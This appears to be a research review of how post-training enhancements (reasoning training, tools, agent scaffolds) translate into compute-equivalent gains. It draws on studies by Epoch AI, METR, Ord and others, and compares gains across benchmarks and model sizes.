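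Post-training enhancements seem to behave differently as models grow. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* fits separate curves to base models' scores with and without a technique, and reports that the gains from chain of thought grow much more with scale than the gains from adding a majority vote over many chains. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. But larger models do not always benefit more. Lifland and colleagues cite OpenAI as saying that GPT-4 gains less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 does. The survey calculated each CEG at whatever scale the original researchers had used, so some of the differences between techniques may be due to differences in model size.

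The most careful measurements of scale dependence concern pretraining methods. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured how the CEG changes with compute by training small transformers and LSTMs on web text. The transformer is the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

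These numbers follow from the slopes of the two curves. The part of the prediction error that training can remove fell in proportion to compute^−0.067 for the LSTM and compute^−0.093 for the transformer. The ratio of the exponents is 0.72, so to reach the same error, the transformer needs compute that grows as the 0.72 power of the LSTM's. Its advantage therefore grows as the 0.28 power of the LSTM's compute, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase.

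Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as newer ways of encoding word positions, each gave a gain of less than a factor of 2 and showed little sign of depending on scale. They estimate that all the innovations they considered, including some whose gains they took from the literature, together gave a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM at 2023 levels of compute. At 10^16 FLOP, the combined gain could be only about 20-fold. The larger figure is extrapolated from networks with at most 29 million parameters and is very sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. When they made that difference 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured error at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

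The choice of baseline can even create a trend. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers with a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. As training compute grows, the CEG of these models rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers, so by that second measure there is no progress.

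Nobody has a comparable function for post-training. Forethought's August 2026 essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues plausibly that reasoning training depends on scale, because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward and a weak model may produce too few. The essay describes the evidence as suggestive. It also mentions that filtering pretraining data works in the opposite direction, helping when compute is scarce but possibly doing harm when there is enough of it.

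### Whether gains multiply

On a straight scaling line, the CEGs of two enhancements multiply exactly when their gains in points add up. For example, if the line rises 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, CEGs of 4 and 2.5 correspond to gains of about 6 and 4 points, and the combined gain of 10 points corresponds to a CEG of 10. Two techniques that fix the same mistakes will have a smaller combined gain. Davidson and colleagues suspect that such overlap is common, since multiplying many CEGs would soon produce absurd totals, but they found few studies that tested enhancements both separately and together.

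Gundlach and colleagues ran such a test for pretraining methods. They removed four newer components from a transformer, one at a time and then all at once. Multiplied together, the separate effects implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the stripped-down one, but the measured factor was 1.33. For all the changes since the LSTM, the predicted factor was 21.7 and the measured factor was 7.9. They suggest that removing a single component exaggerates its value because the remaining components no longer fit together. The size of the shortfall also depends on how efficiency is measured. When they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the measured factor for the four components was 2.7 instead of 1.33.

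One result for agents points the other way. On HotpotQA, Lifland and colleagues estimate a CEG of 4 for ReAct, a simple agent that alternates reasoning with actions, and 400 for LATS. Multiplying these gives 1,600, and their estimate for the two combined is about 1,850. This surprised them, and they were not sure they had read the results correctly. All three estimates also use the doubtful 15-point slope.

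They then tried to estimate what all known enhancements were worth together. They wanted this for the risk assessments of SaferAI, because people can keep improving a stolen or openly released model for years. Their method has three stages:

1. They reduce each published CEG to a value for an "average task". WebGPT's browser, for example, gets 20 for question answering, which they count as two-fifths of what matters, so its average value is 8.
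2. Within each category, they raise each new enhancement's CEG to a power between 0 and 1, its "composability", before multiplying. Retrieval resembles a web browser, so its CEG of 2 gets a power of 0.2 and raises the total for tools only from 8 to 9. Toolformer has a CEG of 7 and a power of 0.3, and brings it to 16.
3. They rank the category totals from highest to lowest and multiply them, raising each one to a smaller power than the one before: 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on.

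The category totals are 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. Their product is about 860 million, but the formula gives a total of about 45,000. Most of that reduction comes from the formula's constant of 0.6, which Lifland and colleagues chose largely by judgement. They consider values from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible, and over that range the total runs from about 1,200 to 2.4 million. The estimated growth of the total is also uncertain, ranging from 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude a year, with a central value of 1.

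Even 45,000 may be too high for some tasks. Lifland and colleagues think it practically impossible for enhancements alone to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would put the CEG for that task below 10,000. They call their inputs guesswork and present the estimate mainly as a reason to run experiments. Their total is too uncertain to use as a forecast, and because it averages over tasks, we can't use it to tell whether hacking gains more than biology.

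### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison between domains should use the same models in every domain. The models should come from one family and share the same pretraining data, with a sensible balance between model size and amount of training text, and they should span several amounts of training compute. Researchers should choose the benchmarks before they see the results, give every system the same inference budget, and test every model with and without the enhancement. They can then compare the two curves to see whether the gain grows with scale, and they don't have to use a slope measured on unenhanced models for a task that only agents can do.

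The slope also needs error bars. Suppose each slope in the opening example is uncertain by 1 point either way. The CEG is then between 3.5 and 4.6 for the benchmark with a slope of 10, and between 100 and 1 million for the one with a slope of 2. If the range for the slope includes zero, the CEG has no upper limit. Wide intervals are normal even with a lot of data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses a large set of published models to estimate the transformer's CEG at 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

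Finally, researchers should report the raw scores alongside the CEG. Lifland and colleagues recommend that future work focus mostly on trends in raw performance, especially over long periods, but raw scores alone would not allow a comparison between a hacking test and a biology test. If researchers also report the starting score, the final score and the slope, readers can tell whether a CEG of 1,000 comes from a 60-point gain or a 6-point gain.

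## Which tasks gained most from reasoning training?

Reasoning training has helped most in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reasoning training raised early models' scores on three maths and science benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Models barely improved at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Much of the gain came from longer answers, so the differences between tasks depend partly on how much thinking a tester allows.

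### How reasoning training works

A chess experiment shows the whole process on a small scale. The models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, learned in three stages:

1. In pretraining, they learned to predict the moves in records of human games.
2. In fine-tuning, they learned to imitate artificial examples of written-out reasoning.
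3. In reinforcement learning, they attempted chess puzzles with known solutions. A program checked their answers, and correct ones earned a reward.

Large language models are trained in much the same way on maths problems and on programming problems that come with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely, without anyone having to mark the individual steps. Habits that tend to precede a correct answer, such as checking a calculation or trying a second method, become more common. Chains of thought often get longer too. In a training run described in DeepSeek's R1 paper, the average answer grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000.

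The finished model therefore does better because it reasons better within a given number of tokens and can make good use of many more. A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) normally combines both effects, but the extra tokens cost money every time someone uses the model.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI fitted an S-curve to the scores of models from one family and used it to estimate the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of a reasoning model over its likely predecessor.

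For a logistic curve between 0% and 100%, the calculation depends only on the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p). If tenfold compute multiplies the odds by m, and reasoning training multiplies them by r, then

CEG = 10^(log r / log m)

For example, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 13.4% and o1 scored 83.3% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths competition. The odds of a correct answer rose about 32-fold. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) would be 32 if tenfold training compute multiplied the odds by 10, and about 320 if it multiplied them by 4.

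Ho and Berg estimated o1's CEG relative to GPT-4o at about 9 on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. They repeated the calculation on the hardest MATH problems and on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME math competition. They also compared GPT-4o with o1-preview, o1 at a lower reasoning effort, and o3. For Anthropic, they compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without "extended thinking". The estimates for both families were between 1 and 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

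The pairs are partly guesswork. Ho and Berg thought that o3 might be based on GPT-4.1, whereas SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o's base model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may also contain improvements unrelated to reasoning. Other developers' models were even harder to use. Google had not disclosed the compute behind its Gemini models, and DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early version of R1, which makes the two harder to compare.

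Each fitted curve also rests on few models, some of which may have seen test questions during training. Newer models benefit from better pretraining methods as well, so fitting a curve as if all their progress came from compute makes it too steep. This would make the estimated CEG of reasoning training too low. The highest estimates are hypothetical, because there isn't enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger.

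### Better reasoning or longer answers?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so comparing the two modes roughly separates the effect of training from that of longer thinking. Ho and Berg found that the two contributed about equally to the CEG. If the total is 10, each contributes a factor of about 3. However, even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20.

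In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord reworked the same data to account for those extra tokens. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of answer length and drew a line through them. He then used the line to estimate the score the model would get with answers as short as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The difference between that estimate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is the gain from training at equal answer length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

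| Benchmark | Training, at equal length | Longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

A straight line cannot hold near 0% or 100%, but Ord reports that longer answers still contribute more than training at equal length with any S-curve he might fit. The table also suggests that the differences between tasks come mostly from longer answers, which added 15 to 45 points, while training at equal length added 4 to 9. With a tight limit on tokens, the three benchmarks would have gained similar amounts. These results cover one model on three maths and science tests, so the pattern may not hold for other tasks.

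These shares also depend on whether the gain from training or from longer answers is measured first. Ord measures the gain from training with answers kept short but, as he acknowledges, training also taught the model to use long ones. His data don't include a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing 30 times as much, but if it improved only slightly, most of the total gain would be due to training.

Separate evidence suggests that reasoning training helps even when the model does not think at length. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested a reasoning model that was made to skip its thinking stage against an ordinary model, giving each several attempts at every problem. The reasoning model still clearly won on AIME problems and on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but the ordinary model caught up on two other maths benchmarks. With a budget below about 3,000 tokens,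 the reasoning model did better when it skipped the thinking than when it did not.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection to Ord. It points out that a larger task takes more tokens just as it takes a person more hours, so "inference scaling" should refer only to gains from spending more relative to what a human would cost for the same task. The distinction matters for agents that take on longer and longer projects, but it does not affect the table above, because the problems in each benchmark stayed the same.

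### Large gains in maths, small ones in writing

The same pattern appeared earlier, when users had to ask models for step-by-step reasoning. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought and direct-answer prompts from 110 papers. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

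Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the improvement from chain of thought came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's answer. Chain of thought mainly helped models carry out calculations, and models did better still when they wrote the problem out formally and passed it to a solver program.

Reasoning training has had a broader effect. Ho and Berg compared reasoning models with their predecessors across Epoch AI's benchmark collection and found essentially no improvement on only about 10% of the benchmarks. Most scores rose by more than 5 points. But the gains varied in size. With a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's CEG was four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models showed little or no advantage on GeoBench, where they guess a photograph's location, or on Lech Mazur's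 Writing benchmark, which tests creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly also found minimal improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview in personal writing and editing.

Some open-ended and visual tasks are exceptions to this pattern. On AidanBench, which asks for many different answers to open-ended questions, o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, even though it was probably trained with more compute. Reasoning models also did better on VPCT, a visual test. Ho and Berg add that benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear, checkable answers, so the share of real work that gains nothing from reasoning training could be well above 10%.

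*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* covers more varied tasks than most benchmarks. Reasoning training helped least on its commonsense, humour, sarcasm and causation tasks, and o3-mini scored lower than GPT-4o on some of them. Increasing model size also helped least on humour, commonsense and causation, although that pattern was less clear. A small gain in points on these tasks therefore does not establish a low compute-equivalent gain (CEG), because a larger model may also gain few points.

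Reasoning can also make social judgements worse. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning and ordinary models from the same series on three tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or intend. The reasoning models scored higher on ToMBench, but lower in most comparisons on HiToM and in all of them on ToMATO. If more pretraining raises ToMATO scores, the CEG on that test is below 1.

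Even within logic, results depend on the kind of inference. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports near-perfect performance where everyday reasoning follows the rules of formal logic, and much weaker performance where the two diverge. For example, most people take "if you mow the lawn, I'll pay you" to mean that they won't be paid if they don't mow, but that does not follow in formal logic.

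### A controlled comparison

Most of these results compare commercial models that differ in unknown ways. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) removed most of those differences in *Scale or Reason?*. They had one large model answer the same prompts twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. They then trained copies of five small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one set of answers or the other. This is distillation, or training a small model on a stronger one's outputs, so the small models did no reinforcement learning.

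The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the approximate size a model trained without reasoning would need to be to match it, found by drawing a straight line between the scores of neighbouring model sizes on a logarithmic scale.

| Task type | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Equivalent size without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, open-ended | 39.9% | 55.4% | Over 14 billion |
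| General, open-ended | 52.2% | 64.7% | 13 billion |
| Maths, multiple-choice | 60.3% | 70.9% | 10 billion |
| General, multiple-choice | 72.0% | 75.6% | 4.6 billion |

If all the base models were trained on the same amount of text, their pretraining compute is proportional to their size, and the CEG ranges from about 1.5 on general multiple-choice questions to more than 4.7 on open-ended maths. This spread, at least threefold, is close to the fourfold difference Ho and Berg found between two benchmarks, and estimating it doesn't require guessing which model came from which.

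The differences between tasks also depend on model size. In the model with 0.5 billion parameters, reasoning lowered the score on general multiple-choice questions by 6 points and raised the score on general open-ended tasks by 16. In the model with 14 billion, it raised both by 8. When training covered only maths, reasoning lowered the score on general open-ended tasks by 24 points in the smallest model and by less than 2 in the largest.

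Reasoning took more compute because the answers were 5 to 20 times as long. For the same fine-tuning compute, a larger model without reasoning usually did at least as well. Reasoning was competitive only on open-ended tasks and in models with at least 7 billion parameters. These totals exclude the base models' pretraining, which is appropriate for a developer who downloads a pretrained model. Reasoning would compare more favorably for a company that does its own pretraining. Boizard and colleagues also found that models kept most of the benefit, with less compute, when only the last 25% to 50% of the training examples contained reasoning.

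### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a comparable CEG for the reasoning models of 2026. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) still lists Ho and Berg's figure as the estimate for reasoning models. It adds that developers disclose too little about post-training compute to work out a trend.

Trends in raw performance are easier to follow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress. Progress sped up on three of them when reasoning models arrived: a general index of capabilities, an index of maths benchmarks, and the length of task that models can complete half the time, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. On these three measures, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

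The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it also tests programming. Models have only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. Progress on a programming test may therefore depend on how closely the test resembles the training. The evidence is weak because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

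Current models also have uneven strengths. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set a record of 170 on Epoch's maths index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. We can't convert this difference into CEGs without knowing the models' pretraining compute and their scores before post-training.

### The rising cost of reinforcement learning

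Like the fine-tuning of 2023, the reinforcement learning behind the first reasoning models used little compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until reasoning training arrived in late 2024. Suppose a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. If the new techniques have a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 10, a model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would match its performance.

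This helps explain why GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 in the same way would have required more experiments, time and training data, while competitors were already ahead in coding.

Such savings shrink as reinforcement learning uses more compute. If it uses 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%, but if it already uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to an equal amount in eight months. xAI's chart from the July 2025 launch of Grok 4 already showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

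Post-training has gone further in specialised coding models. The marketing company Digital Applied reports that post-training Cursor's Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining its base model. Cursor explains in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that this later model began to solve most of its training problems, so the developers had to keep producing harder ones. They used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for the previous version. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the program passes its original tests. A single attempt can take hundreds of thousands of tokens.

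With shares this large, a CEG that counts only pretraining compute overstates the saving. Suppose reinforcement learning has a CEG of 10 on some task. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, the net gain is 9.9. If it uses as much compute as pretraining, the net gain is 5. If it makes up 85% of the total, as it does for Composer 2.5, the whole run takes 6.7 times as much compute as pretraining alone, and the net gain is only 1.5. On a task with a CEG below 6.7, using the same compute for extra pretraining would have improved performance more.

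Ord has also argued that further reinforcement learning will bring poor returns. On OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. The inference line is twice as steep, so matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Other rough estimates equate a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute with a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, which is about the step from one GPT generation to the next. By this reasoning, matching that step would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. In late 2025, Ord thought that perhaps one more tenfold increase would be affordable.

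Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts that thinking longer is often more efficient than further training for tasks a model can already solve that way. But it calls the data behind Ord's slope thin and argues that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. The price of reaching a given level of performance also falls quickly, and training can let models solve tasks that no amount of extra thinking would have solved before.

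The chess experiment gives another reason not to extend Ord's slope very far. In that experiment, the rate at which scores rose during reinforcement learning increased roughly linearly with the amount of pretraining data. Ord's slope was measured on models built from GPT-4o, so it may be too low for models with better pretraining. It also comes from a maths competition, so it does not establish how much performance in biology or persuasion would improve with further reinforcement learning.

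## How much do scaffolds add to coding and computer-use agents?

A model needs a scaffold to act as an agent, and a poor one can waste much of the model's ability. Replacing one competent scaffold with another usually changes a current model's score on coding tasks by only a few points, though it can multiply the cost. Gains of 15 to 30 points occur mostly when the simpler scaffold lacks a useful tool, runs out of context space or does not suit the model. Hardly any of these results can be converted into equivalent training compute.

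### What a scaffold does in a run

SWE-bench is a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software projects. For each task, the scaffold sends the model the report, some instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a search for a function's name. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. This repeats until the model submits a fix, and the benchmark's tests then check whether it works.

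ReAct is little more than this loop. METR uses ReAct for many of its own tests and describes how three other scaffolds differ from it. Before every action, METR's Triframe calls the model once for advice, several times in parallel to propose actions, and several more times to compare the proposals. It then takes the highest-rated action. OpenAI's Codex is also a simple loop, but it has a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code can also start helper agents that search the code or plan the next steps. Codex and Claude Code both give the model much longer instructions, including to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

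The conversation grows with every step, but a model can only read a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, 2026) built a scaffold that deals with this in two stages. When the conversation fills 60% of the usable window, the scaffold replaces old tool results with short stubs. If the conversation still fills 85%, the scaffold has the model summarise the oldest events. The scaffold also keeps a written plan that the model can update, checks Python files for errors after each edit, and warns the model when it has made the same call five times in a row.

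Scaffolds use extra tokens. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step. OpenCode, an open-source alternative, sends 7,000, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line, sends 800.

### Evidence for large effects

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares SWE-bench results over time for the strongest model in a simple ReAct scaffold and the strongest model in the best scaffold from outside developers. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Even the newest models in a simple scaffold did not match the best agent of the previous generation.

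The institute's latest tests show signs that the scores of elaborate and simple scaffolds are converging. This may be because scaffolds now matter less, because scores are close to the benchmark's ceiling, or because scaffold developers have not yet adapted to the newest models. The comparison also favours elaborate scaffolds, because it compares the best of many with a single simple one.

*Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests 18 models on benchmarks for coding, web browsing, science and general assistance. HAL typically runs a model in a general-purpose scaffold and in one made for the benchmark. In the strongest cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. With price and benchmark held constant, the scaffold explained more of the remaining variation in scores than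 the model did.

Changing the scaffold also reordered the models on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. When HAL's scaffold changed, any two models had only a 58% chance of staying in the same order.

Starace (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, testing five models in three scaffolds. The first was ReAct, and the second used separate calls to the model to plan the work, carry it out and check the answer. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan before it started. On the harder of two sets of questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% correctly with ReAct and 84% with the plan-act-check scaffold. Starace compares this 28-point difference with an earlier result on SWE-bench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the tasks with little elicitation and 62% with much more.

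The 28-point difference depends on how Starace treats missing runs. Of 6,255 planned runs, 348 did not finish, all of them with Claude models and most because of a software fault in how Anthropic's servers reported failed web requests. The difference is 28 points if the runs with this fault are left out, but 14 points if they count as wrong answers. Leaving them out may inflate the scores of the more elaborate scaffolds, because the fault arose after the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from long conversations, and long conversations probably involved harder questions.

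### Evidence for small effects

METR (2024) made an early comparison of how much a developer gains from further training and how much an evaluator gains from a better scaffold. It gave successive versions of GPT-4 the same 195 tasks, ranging from simple programming to GAIA questions. In a basic scaffold, OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% for the base model to 30% for the June 2023 version, a gain METR reports as 26 points, calculated before rounding.

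METR then improved the scaffold by rewriting the prompts, adding tools for browsing and editing files, and having the model propose eight actions at every step. A second model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, chose among them. Together, these changes added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source agents did worse than METR's basic scaffold, so a more elaborate scaffold did not always help. The 26 points may be too high, since METR spent only a day or two looking for good prompts for the base model.

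In February 2026, METR tested whether the Claude Code and Codex scaffolds would lengthen models' time horizons, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what we would expect if the two scaffolds were equally good. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed the time horizon.

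These tests may underestimate both products, which are designed for a user to check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a task by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond. METR also tested the ordinary GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version made for that scaffold. METR doubts that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but even a somewhat smaller gain would be important.

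Agents' results also vary from one run to the next, and most studies run each combination of model and scaffold only once. Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard SWE-bench tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, the same share as repeating a run. Switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds. They calculate that a study with 45 tasks would miss even a 13-point difference about half the time.

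*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for three open-weight models on 642 harder software tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Two of the models already solved over 95% of the tasks, so a better scaffold had little room to help them.

### Why the results differ

Gundlach and colleagues' analysis of HAL and the study by Dan and colleagues measure different things, so their differing results do not necessarily conflict. Gundlach and colleagues compare scores at a given price, so a scaffold that achieves the same accuracy for much less money counts as an improvement. Dan and colleagues look only at success or failure, though token use also varied between scaffolds in their data. The model Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million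 in a scaffold called Pi. The HAL regression also favours scaffolds because most of them appear on only one benchmark. It can therefore fit each of those scaffolds' effects to a single benchmark, while it uses the same effect for a model on every benchmark.

Other experiments confirm that token use varies more than accuracy between scaffolds. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but the scaffold that used the most tokens per solved task used about 40 times as many as the one that used the fewest. Using more tokens does not always improve accuracy. They cite a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one scaffold and 52.1% in another that used 65 times as many input tokens.

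The size of a gain also depends on the scaffold it starts from. HAL's general-purpose scaffold does everything, including web searches, by writing Python code, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on that choice. A scaffold that is badly connected to the benchmark makes an even weaker baseline. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. In their own data, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with the model Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it did not ask the model to continue when a reply reached the length limit.

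Limits on the conversation's length can matter more than any of this. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model a context window of only about 20,000 tokens. Shortening old tool results and responding to stalled work raised the number of SWE-bench tasks it solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. Fan and colleagues found that managing the context added an average of 36 points on SWE-bench with a 32,000-token window, but fewer than 3 points with a 128,000-token window. Most of the gain came from runs that would otherwise have hit the limit and stopped. Studies that give models large windows will therefore find smaller effects.

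The effect of a scaffold depends on the task. Giving Mistral-Medium-3.5 ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files, instead of a bare command line, raised its score on SWE-bench by 23 points. The same tools lowered its score by 7 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. GAIA depends more on finding information online, so differences in search tools can have a large effect on its scores. There is less evidence on agents that use ordinary office software. Liu and Han tested one DeepSeek model on spreadsheet editing and ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two scaffolds.

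A model may also do best in the scaffold that its developer used for training. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of HAL's benchmarks, and Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may improve the models and Claude Code together. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a finding that proprietary models perform best in their developers' own agent software. Liu and Han describe an experiment in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold scored up to 29 points lower when moved to another.

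But models don't always specialise in this way. When Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 on the 45 hard tasks, it solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. METR's results for Opus 4.5 also show no advantage for Claude Code. Frontier models seem to transfer well between coding scaffolds, which have similar tools, but a smaller model fine-tuned on a single scaffold may not.

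### Do stronger models need scaffolds less?

Starace registered in advance, and then rejected, the prediction that stronger models depend less on scaffolds. The prediction was plausible because a stronger model should be better at planning its work and noticing its mistakes without a scaffold's help. On GAIA's harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 26 points for Claude Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. The gap did shrink as the models became more capable on the easier questions, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

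However, ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Comparing only the two with the same tools isolates the effect of how the scaffold organises the work. The table uses Starace's results for the harder questions, excluding the runs affected by the software fault.

| Model | Gap across all three scaffolds | Gap between the two with equal tools |
|---|---|---|
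| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.2 points | 26.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1 points | 3.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7 points | 10.9 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 points | 4.3 points |

When the scaffolds have the same tools, the rejected prediction holds for the Claude models. Haiku's score depended heavily on the scaffold, while Opus's barely changed. Much of the 28-point swing for Opus may therefore come from the search tool rather than from planning or checking. Gemini is an exception, since it scored 11 points higher when it wrote a complete plan first.

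Starace also switched reasoning off for every model to save money, although the original plan was to leave it on. A scaffold that makes a model plan and check its work may partly replace the reasoning the model would otherwise do, so the scaffold's advantage could be smaller with reasoning on. Liu and Han found some evidence for this: when they turned off reasoning for one Qwen model, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the two fuller scaffolds. This test covered only 45 tasks, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

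Fan and colleagues offer a better test, because they varied one component at a time in three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model. The table shows how many points each component added on SWE-bench. In the table, "context management" means stubs combined with summaries.

| Component | 30 billion parameters | 120 billion | 550 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan | +11.6 | −2.6 | −2.0 |
| Ready-made tools instead of a command line | +15.0 | +1.6 | −3.6 |
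| Context management, 128,000-token window | +0.4 | +3.8 | +6.0 |
| Context management, 32,000-token window | +11.8 | +30.8 | +49.2 |

The smallest model often stopped before changing any code, and a written plan kept it working. The largest model did not need this help, though the plan cut its cost by about 30% because the model spent less time rechecking finished work. It also did slightly better with only a command line, where it could combine several operations in one command. Context management helped stronger models more, because a strong model that runs out of context fails many tasks it could have solved, while a weak model would have failed most of them anyway.

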